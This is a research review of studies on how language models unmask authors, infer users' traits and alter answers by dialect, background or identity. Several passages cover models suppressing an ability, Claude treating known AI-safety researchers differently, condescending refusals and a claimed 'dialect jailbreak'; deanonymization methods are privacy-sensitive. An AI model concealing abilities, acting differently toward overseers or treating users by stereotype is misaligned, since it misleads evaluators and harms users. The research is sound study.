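A model receives some information about the user directly and doesn't have to guess it. Claude Code, for example, passes on the user's e-mail address. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) noticed this in an early test for *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, when they asked who had written a text and Claude Code quoted the e-mail address of the account holder, who was the author. They ran nearly all their later tests through the API, the interface for programmers, to keep account details from the model.

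Coding tools also load memory files, which hold notes from earlier sessions, and work in folders whose names often include the user's name. Chat apps can give the model the name and preferences from a user's settings. Users reveal more through the facts they mention, such as a job or a husband, and through how they write.

Deleting the explicit cues doesn't make a user anonymous. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from real conversations between programmers and coding assistants. They assumed the AI company already knew who wrote the oldest three quarters of the conversations, and used embeddings to match each newer conversation to the most similar older one. Some of the newer conversations came from people with no older ones, so the method also had to recognize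 when there was no correct match.

Pham and colleagues set the threshold so that the method wrongly matched at least one conversation for 10% of the strangers. It correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the known users, although there were only about 30 of them. In WildChat, a collection of general chats with 500 to 1,500 known users in each test, it did so for at most about 10%. Rewriting the messages in a uniform style did little to hide the users, so the programmers were probably recognizable partly because they returned to the same projects. A company could match users this way from stored conversations, but the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot does so while answering.

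### Named from 125 words

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 the start of an unpublished column in April 2026. It named her as the most likely author from 125 words about a Ukrainian television series. ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, two other well-known writers.

Piper had turned off the chatbot's memory and was using its incognito mode. To check that her account hadn't revealed her identity, she repeated the test through the API and asked a friend to run it on his computer. Both got the same answer. Claude also recognised her from a school progress report, a film review, though she had never published one, and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. With a fantasy novel, it needed about 500 words to identify her.

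The model's explanations were often nonsense. One was that effective altruists, whose movement Piper writes about, famously love the film she had reviewed. Such explanations are poor evidence of which cues a model used.

Claude failed to recognize texts by friends of Piper's who publish little, but it sometimes named other people from the same chat group, including Piper. One of her readers suggested that the model might have learned that Piper likes to play this guessing game, which would make her a good guess whenever someone asks. Claude at first gave another reader the wrong names, mostly those of writers listed in the reader's settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

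The guessing-game explanation doesn't fit people who are not known for the game, and Claude recognised some of them too:

- Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, a programmer with a small online following, cleared his custom instructions and set his name to "Unknown Visitor". Claude still identified him reliably.
- Olli Järviniemi got his own name about half the time from a few short messages, some of them translated from Finnish, as he reports in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*.
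- Megan McArdle, a better-known columnist at the *Washington Post*, needed 1,132 words of an unpublished novel but fewer of a eulogy for her mother, according to FlowingData.

Others had less success. One writer counted four hits and four misses, and thought the hits came from the topic rather than the style.

### Why the next version did worse

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, is dated May 28, about six weeks later. Users soon reported that this version often refused to guess and replied that it could not do the task. One little-known writer whom Opus 4.7 had named never got the right name from Opus 4.8. The new version identified a better-known writer from one text but not from another that Opus 4.7 had recognised.

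Users proposed several explanations:

- Anthropic may have trained the model to hide the ability, perhaps to protect anonymous writers. Some of its failed attempts came suspiciously close to the right person before it gave up.
- Training for honesty may have discouraged uncertain guesses. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, found the model more honest across the board.
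- The model may simply have been weaker in some respects. It also did worse than Opus 4.7 on a test of running a simulated vending business.
- The training data may have contained less human writing and more text from other models, which would have given the model fewer examples of each person's style.

Refusals fit the first two explanations best. Lost ability better explains wrong names, although a model trained not to reveal the right names could also produce them. Desai and colleagues found that the newest models rarely refuse and that Anthropic's are the best at the task, which makes a lasting policy of suppression unlikely. But Anthropic could have changed its policy, and these anecdotes can't show which explanation is correct.

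### Author recognition at scale

Anecdotes also exaggerate how often recognition works, since people are more likely to post about a startling success than a failure. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues measured it systematically. They tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. Another model with web access then tried to identify the person. It was right for 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

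They also matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set each method to be right in 99% of the matches it proposed, and measured *recall*, the share of people it correctly matched:

| Method | Recall |
|---|---|
| Older method, based on a fixed list of attributes such as employer and city | 0.1% |
| Comparing embeddings of summaries written by a language model | 4.4% |
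| The same, with language models choosing from the 100 closest accounts and checking the choice | 45.1% |

People who publicly link their accounts are not trying to hide, so recall would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues also relied mainly on what people had said about their lives. A LinkedIn page contains few clues to how someone writes on a forum.

Recognising authors without such biographical facts was much harder for older models. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on news articles. For each article, the model used the web and its own knowledge to list 20 possible authors. The list included the real author for only 1.2% of the articles, compared with 78.1% when the model had a database of journalists' earlier articles.

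By December 2026, models could do much better without a database. Desai and colleagues gave them one text at a time, with no web access, candidate list or writing samples. The strictest test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the names of the 3,342 reviewers had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. Reviewers tend to work on the subjects they review, so some of this success probably comes from the reviews' content rather than their style.

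Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. For people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year, it was right 69% of the time. It did far better in a forum about the programming language C++ (79%) than in one about anthropology (13%).

Accuracy depended heavily on whether the model was already familiar with the writer. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only each author's name and asked how familiar it was with them. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92% of the stories by authors it described as very familiar, and none of the 91 stories by authors it described as unfamiliar. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more.

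All of these tests asked the model for a name. They don't show that a model works out who is asking during an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, or that it would change its answer if it did. A well-known researcher's e-mail address had a small effect on Claude's answers, which suggests that recognising someone can matter, but in that case the model was given the name.

### The user model inside the network

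Most people have not published enough for a chatbot to name them, but it can still estimate what kind of person they are. A *user model* is a language model's internal estimate of who it is talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta.

The researchers first needed conversations with users whose traits they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 with invented users, specifying each user's age group, gender, education or socioeconomic status. As a check, they asked GPT-4 to infer the trait from the conversation. Its answer matched the assigned trait 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not judge education reliably.

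Chen and colleagues then ran the conversations through LLaMa2Chat. After the user's last message, they added the beginning of a reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at its last word. They trained linear probes to predict the trait from these activations. They trained a second set, called control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's message.

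To test whether the chatbot used this information, they steered it. The weights of a probe define a direction *v* in the space of activations, for example from low to high socioeconomic status. They replaced the activations *x* with

*x* + *N* × *v*, with *N* = 8 for the control probes,

in ten of the network's layers while it wrote its answer. For each trait, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the chatbot in opposite directions, and GPT-4 had to say which answer went with which kind of user. Guessing would be right about half the time.

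| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, first probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success, first probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading the traits but better at changing the answers, another case where decodability and reliance come apart.

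Steering could change the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone. When Chen and colleagues asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After they steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

This is strong evidence that the chatbot's answers can depend on its user model. We can't tell from it how often they do, because the researchers picked questions where the user's traits were likely to matter, and the steering may have pushed the activations further than a real conversation would. The invented users may also have been more stereotypical than real ones, which would make their traits easier to detect.

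Chen and colleagues therefore had 19 people chat with a version that displayed its estimates. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on invented users. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Participants could also change the estimates. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set the estimate of socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day one.

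### Which words give a user away?

A follow-up from 2026, *What gives you away*, used matched swaps to find out which words move these estimates. Its author took 48 neutral messages to a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and made 520 pairs that differed in only one feature, such as an emoji or a typo. Probes then measured how each edit changed the model's estimate of the user:

- Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of pairs, always from male to female.
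- More complex grammar raised the estimate of education, while typos and missing punctuation tended to lower it.
- Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget words such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16.
- British spelling and written-out contractions had almost no effect.

The gender probe leaned strongly towards "male" by default. It gave a neutral message a score of about +2.75 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability of "male" divided by the probability of "female"), which is a 94% probability of "male". "As a dad of three" added 2.75 to the score, raising the probability to 99.6%. "As a mum of three" was equally strong evidence in the other direction, but subtracting 2.75 only cancelled the default lean and left the probability at 50%.

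The assumption could come from the probe rather than the model, so the probe's readings are a more reliable guide to the direction of a change than to the model's actual belief. But the model itself answered "male" 78% of the time when asked outright after a neutral message. The directions were consistent, and three other open models of up to 9 billion weights ranked the effects similarly, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92.

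Larger models seem to form such estimates too, but may use them selectively. In informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, one invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating a flat. Gemini estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000. But when both users asked the same question about salary earlier, it had suggested almost the same figure, about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second.

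Book and travel recommendations changed more. Requests with an emoji got more romance novels, and blunter ones got more science fiction. Developers may have trained these models not to act on class or gender where doing so would look like discrimination, but there are simpler explanations. Gemini estimated the incomes only after giving its advice, so it may not have formed the estimates earlier. An emoji may also indicate a taste for light reading, whatever the user's gender.

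### Wrong guesses

A wrong guess about the user can shape an answer as much as a right one. In Chen and colleagues' study, the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to a man who had said nothing about his gender, because its user model had classified him as a woman.

Some models guess who is asking even when the question contains no clues. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions and asked them to infer the asker's gender, race, education, location and socioeconomic status. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 nearly always guessed, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. The typical guess was a white, well-educated and well-off man from a city. Because the prompt invited the models to guess, the results show how readily they guess on request, not what they assume in ordinary use.

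Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested what models make up when they have a little information. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, then set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four groups:

- grounded claims, which repeat what the user said
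- reasonable claims, which go one common-sense step further
- stereotypes, which rest on the user's group or occupation
- fabrications, which rest on nothing

The *over-inference rate* is the share of claims that are stereotypes or fabrications. It averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. Fabrications (31.1% of claims) were about three times as common as stereotypes (10.5%). The sorting seems reliable, because a person who independently sorted 400 of the claims agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inferred.

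A claim counted as over-inferred if the three facts didn't support it, even when it happened to match the user's full profile, so the 41.6% rate is not the share of claims that were false. Some of the tasks also almost required the models to make things up. The rate was 27.0% for choosing a gift and 57.8% for describing the user's home, which the models had no way of knowing about. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were wrong. The models could often tell what the evidence supported, but went beyond it when the task called for detail.

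Guesses do more lasting harm if a chatbot stores them. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had each model keep notes on two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred traits to 125. They still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user after the user mentioned visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Sun and colleagues had instructed the models to keep earlier notes, which explains some of the growth, but no model withdrew an inference in response to a later contradiction from the user.

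### Recognising other models

The asker may also be another language model. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, showed models an answer and asked which of five model families had produced it. Models were best at recognising their own family. They identified the family correctly 33.8% of the time for models released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time for newer ones. Telling a model who its partner was could also change its behaviour. When a model explained a maths problem to a weaker one, telling it the weaker model's name improved the weaker model's accuracy by up to 10%.

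Newer models can recognise text from some developers' models almost perfectly. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Opus 5.5 had no list of options to choose from. It named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 20% of texts from eight other developers' models. It attributed nearly all the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, which may be because Moonshot trained its models on Claude's answers, as Anthropic has alleged.

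## Do dialect, spelling and stated background change the answer?

Dialect, spelling and stated background can all change a language model's answer, even to questions about symptoms, salaries or the law where they should make no difference. In realistic tests, the average effects are mostly small. But individual answers often change, and the direction of the effect can reverse when the same fact about the asker reaches the model in a different way.

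### One meaning, two dialects

Since the 1960s, sociolinguists have used the *matched-guise technique* to study prejudice about speech. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. In the strictest version, the same person makes both recordings, so listeners can't be reacting to a different voice.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test for language models. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a translation into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into an unfinished sentence about what a person who says this tends to be, and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible next word.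 If "lazy" gets 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the other, the model associates the word more with AAE. This is a matched swap in which the dialect is the source cue, and no prompt mentioned race.

GPT-4's five strongest associations with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, its top five were all positive and included "intelligent" and "brilliant". The models also linked AAE to jobs such as cook and guard, and standard English to those such as professor and economist.

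Hofmann and colleagues then invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Across the models, AAE raised the conviction rate from 62.1% to 68.7%. When the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between a life sentence and the death penalty, AAE raised the rate of death sentences from 22.8% to 27.7%. The experiment shows that dialect can change a decision when the model has no other evidence, but it doesn't measure how much dialect would matter alongside real evidence.

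The 12 models in the study range from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so these percentages may not hold for current ones. But progress alone may not solve the problem, since larger models had stronger negative associations with AAE than smaller ones. Training on human feedback improved the models' answers to direct questions about African Americans, but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect.

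### Bavarian and Low German

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found similar prejudice in ten newer models, including GPT-5 Mini. They collected 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional varieties, such as Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

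Each prompt presented the two versions of a text as the work of two writers. The model had to divide a list of adjectives between the writers or make a decision about them, such as which writer to send to a careers stall for psychiatrists and which to send to a stall for farmworkers. For decisions, the bias score is the share of stereotyped choices minus the share of opposite ones, so 0 means no bias and 1 means every choice fits the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, so about 95% of its choices fitted the stereotype that dialect speakers are uneducated.

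The score is so high partly because the model sees both writers side by side and has to separate them, which can turn a slight preference into the same choice nearly every time. The score is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would treat a Bavarian who asks it a question with no other writer to compare.

Unlike in the American study, telling the models that a writer uses dialect usually produced more bias than showing them the dialect. On the decision task, this happened in 88% of the comparisons with a significant difference. Bui and colleagues point out that safety work has focused on racism and sexism and mostly overlooked dialect, so developers may never have trained the models to avoid open prejudice against dialect speakers.

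### Real conversations before the same question

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* used 8,011 real conversations between various chatbots and 1,396 people who had given their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. The researchers put a whole conversation before a new question, kept the question's wording the same, and compared the answers that different groups would have received. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The models were a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion.

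The study has two measures, and they give very different impressions:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of questions on which a model's answers to one group differ significantly from its answers to a reference group. Llama 3's medical advice differed between Black and White users on just under half of the questions. For some groups and subjects, the share was above half.
- *Bias* is the average difference across all questions on a subject. The largest average gap in recommended salary between genders or ethnic groups was just over $400. For yes-or-no questions, the effects of gender and ethnicity were mostly no larger than about 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50% to 52.5%.

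Both results can be true because even a tiny difference is statistically significant with thousands of conversations in front of each question. A sensitivity of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the answers changed. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, and those answers are the easiest to change.

The differences didn't all favour the same people. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White ones, and told women less often than men that they were eligible for benefits. But Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, and most non-White groups were more likely to be told to see a doctor. Older people were less likely to be told this, and got lower salary recommendations.

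This design is realistic, but it can't show which cue in a conversation changed the answer. The conversations differ in topic as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so any difference between Black and White users may be partly due to region.

### Nine ways to change a patient's message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed the message itself. They started with 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. They then made nine altered versions of each:

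- Two changed the patient's gender or removed all signs of it.
- Two changed the tone, making the patient sound either unsure or more dramatic ("colourful").
- Five changed only the typing: exclamation marks, typos, extra white space, all lower case and all capitals.

The researchers gave the messages to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. A language model then read each answer and recorded whether it advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or have a test or something similar.

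A chatbot may give different advice when it gets the same message twice. The researchers therefore measured how often advice changed when they simply reran the original message, and subtracted this from the changes they saw after altering it. The table shows what was left for advice about self-care, in percentage points, averaged over the four models:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to self-care | Wrongly changed to self-care |
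|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Unsure tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Every figure except the 1.0 for typos is statistically significant. The last column uses clinicians' answers as the standard, which covered only some of the cases.

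The models wrongly told more patients that they could stay at home, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. After the researchers added white space, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

A model can react to white space without inferring anything about who wrote the message, so these results alone don't show that the models based their advice on assumptions about the patient. To test for such assumptions, Gourabathina and colleagues removed all signs of gender from the messages and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. Changes to a message then affected the advice differently depending on whether the model took the patient for a woman or a man. That suggests a link between the guess and the advice, but the same features of a message could have influenced both.

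### Would a doctor change the advice too?

Changing the style of a message can also change its meaning. A patient who says the pain is sharp gives a doctor different information from one who is unsure, and a good doctor might respond differently. To find out whether a model overreacts, we need to know how clinicians respond to the same two messages.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave 800 medical texts to 36 medical students and four language models. No student saw two versions of the same case. The students recommended self-care more often than the models did, by about 37 percentage points on average. The researchers concluded that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students, because the students' answers had higher *mutual information*, a measure of how much the answer to the original text helps predict the answer to the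 altered one.

That is weaker evidence than it seems, because mutual information is low for anyone who gives nearly every case the same answer. A model that recommends self-care in 1% of cases, and always gives the same advice for the same case, scores only 0.08 bits, while an equally consistent student who recommends self-care in 40% of cases scores 0.97 bits. The models in this study almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended tests or referrals, so they could have scored low even if their advice was perfectly stable.

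Changes in presentation also affected the students. After GPT-4 had turned a case into a dialogue and then a summary, they recommended self-care over 30% more often than for the original text. The models' average recommendations barely changed.

*Sense and Sensitivity*, a benchmark from September 2026, makes a better comparison. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience and tested five models. The correct answer for each case was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version. On the original versions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. A colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

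To deal with the objection about meaning, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the change. The table shows how much accuracy changed on those cases, averaged over two changes of gender and two of tone:

| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
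| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' figure is close to zero partly because the researchers selected cases on which the physicians' majority view was stable. The models' losses are more informative. If the rewriting had changed the symptoms enough to justify different advice, the physicians' majority answer should usually have changed too. The two versions may still differ medically, since a physician can become less certain and still give the same yes-or-no answer, but it is hard to explain losses of 13 or 14 points by such differences.

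These models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and altering the message often made this worse, whereas the models in the earlier study, *The Medium is the Message*, shifted towards self-care. The two studies used different models, so the evidence that advice is unstable is stronger than the evidence that it shifts in a particular direction.

### Other ways to hold the meaning still

Extra white space and capital letters are the cleanest changes to test because they leave every word in place, so their effects on medical advice can't come from a change in the described symptoms. Typos are slightly less clean because they can make a word ambiguous.

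Researchers can't convert text into another dialect mechanically, so they rely on translations that keep the meaning as close as possible. A model might still do worse with the dialect version because it is less able to process that dialect. Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of model sizes counts against this explanation for African American English (AAE), because the larger models predicted AAE text better but had more negative associations with it.

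Bui and colleagues tested whether the models treated dialect as text full of mistakes. They damaged the standard German versions by picking each word with 50% probability and misspelling, deleting or replacing it, or adding another word. The models were still generally more biased against the dialect than against the damaged text, for every trait except friendliness. The bias also varied little between topics, from biography to geography.

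Putting different conversations before an identical question avoids having to translate the question, which could make it harder or change its meaning. But the topics of those conversations may also affect the answer. An earlier discussion of unpaid bills, for instance, might change a salary recommendation whatever dialect the user wrote in.

### A short biography before the question

Researchers can also leave the question alone and tell the model who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that three models from 2024 answered correctly:

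| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

The effect differed considerably among the three models. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Claude's fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, but by only 4 for the less educated American and 1 for the highly educated Iranian, so most of the drop came from combining less education with Iranian origin.

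Llama's accuracy fell by 21 points with the highly educated American's biography, more than with the less educated American's. Yet with six other biographies of highly educated people, adapted from those of real PhD students, it got 89% to 91% right, slightly more than with no biography. Something in that particular American's biography must therefore have caused the drop, not education or nationality alone. Researchers who compared only the less educated Iranian's biography with no biography would have attributed Llama's whole 23-point drop to the person's background, even though the educated American's biography lowered accuracy almost as much.

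Claude also declined to choose an answer more often for less educated foreign users, doing so on almost 11% of their questions across the experiments, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, with some imitating broken English.

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested some newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of factual questions. When asking where the German scientist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the asker could claim to be a trainee in his field, a would-be shipbroker, or a conspiracy theorist who believes that powerful institutions have tampered with academic records. The shipbroker is a useful control because an irrelevant biography shows how much any extra text affects the answer.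 Even after the researchers took basic steps to prevent it, self-descriptions could make models answer factual questions wrongly.

### Saying it or sounding like it

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of stated background and dialect. They asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In others, he gave no biography but phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. The sentences to complete were the same across all versions of the prompt.

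One of the models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The other, Gemma-3-12B, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. But almost 98% of its refusals were not statements that it couldn't help. They were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Each kind of prompt produced roughly 2,200 responses, and the evasions divided as follows:

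- 630 when the user said he was Black
- 848 in total for the two other biographies
- 116 for the instruction in AAE
- 95 for standard English with no biography
- 16 for Singaporean English.

Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rate for dialects a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. The counts don't support this for AAE, which produced slightly more evasions than standard English with no biography. The biographies raised the number of evasions, and the one that mentioned being Black raised it most.

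The study also used only one wording for each dialect, and a phrase such as "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" may not represent how AAE speakers write to a chatbot, so we can't separate the effect of the dialect from that of the sentence. The comparison between biographies is cleaner because only the word for the user's race or nationality changed.

### The same group, different results

Most studies use a single cue, such as a name, to represent a whole group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the choice of cue matters. They sent GPT-5.2 and two smaller models 14.8 million prompts asking for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled race through first names, earlier conversations, explicit labels and African American English (AAE).

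For every question, the researchers calculated how far each cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without any cue. They then correlated these changes across questions for each pair of cues. The average correlation was about 0.66 between different cues for the same racial group, and about 0.98 between the same kind of cue for Black and White users. So notes with typically Black names and notes with typically White names had almost the same effect, probably because much of the change came from adding a note of any kind. African American English (AAE) correlated least with the other cues, at 0.49 on average.

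A correlation can be high even when there is a constant gap between two groups, so Tonneau and colleagues also compared average answers. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no difference between Black and White users. Dialect and explicit labels often produced a difference, but not a consistent one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

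Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found the same problem with six cues and seven models. They tested for differences by age, gender and ethnicity on eight tasks, which makes 24 possible findings for each cue. A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference in only one of the 24 cases, while an explicit statement of identity in the user's message did so in 20. Real earlier conversations did so in nine cases, even though the researchers had excluded any explicit mention of identity, so traces in the style or topic of ordinary conversation can be enough to change an answer.

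Weeber and colleagues also found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between answers under different cues, but this doesn't show that the cues have the same effect. They correlated the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes in the answers. If a question plainly deserves a "yes", a model will answer "yes" under every cue, which raises the correlation between answers whether or not the cues have similar effects.

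Two studies found opposite effects of age. When real conversations preceded the question, *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* found that older people got lower salary recommendations and less advice to see a doctor. Weeber and colleagues took questions from the same collection and found that, when the prompt stated the user's age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and told them to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often.

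The two studies did not test exactly the same models, which may explain some of the reversal. But a stated age also gives a model a reason to assume more work experience or poorer health, and Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a stated age as a request to take age into account. People rarely mention their age before asking about a salary, so tests that state it explicitly probably exaggerate how much a chatbot adjusts its answers in ordinary use.

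## Do models treat particular people and organisations differently?

Models do treat particular people and organisations differently in the cases researchers have tested, but the average difference is small and only a few names produce large ones. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. In one, researchers gave Claude the identities of well-known AI researchers and measured its answers to unrelated questions. In the other, researchers told DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which organisation its code was for and counted how often the code had security flaws.

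### Separating the name from the employer

Zhong and colleagues published their study of user awareness in August 2026 with Transluce, an AI research organisation. They put together four groups of 70 users, and the table gives an example from each:

| Group | Name | Background | E-mail address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people (invented) | Kyle Joffrion | student | Gmail |
| Well-known AI figures | Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | MIRI |
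| Affiliation twins (invented) | Kyle Joffrion | MIRI | MIRI |
| Other celebrities | Christian Klien | racing driver | Gmail |

MIRI is the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky founded. He and his twin have the same employer, so if a model treats them differently, the name must be the reason. The twin and the student have the same name, so any difference in how the model treats them must come from the employer.

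The researchers chose the 70 AI figures by hand and leaned towards people in AI safety, who make up 23 of them. The celebrities include actors, footballers and singers.

In the main set-up, Claude Code gave the model an e-mail address and a memory file with the user's name and background. Another version gave only the address. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people whose name and background were in the file.

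### Four tasks that don't depend on the user

All 280 users sent the same questions, about 100 for each task, so every comparison was a matched swap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other three tasks:

- **Predicting its own behaviour.** The model read a dilemma and chose yes or no. In one, an AI agent has to decide whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who isn't on the list. The model then said how confident it was that it would really act that way.
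- **Estimating its own ability.** It gave its chance of solving a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, without trying to solve it.
- **Grading.** It scored a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10.
- **Borderline requests.** It answered questions that sound harmful but may be innocent, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. Another model, which could not see who the user was, judged whether the reply refused, gave real help or showed suspicion.

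Claude's confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower on average for the well-known AI figures than for ordinary people. Its estimated chance of solving a hard question was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. It also more often wrote out reasoning before answering, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests.

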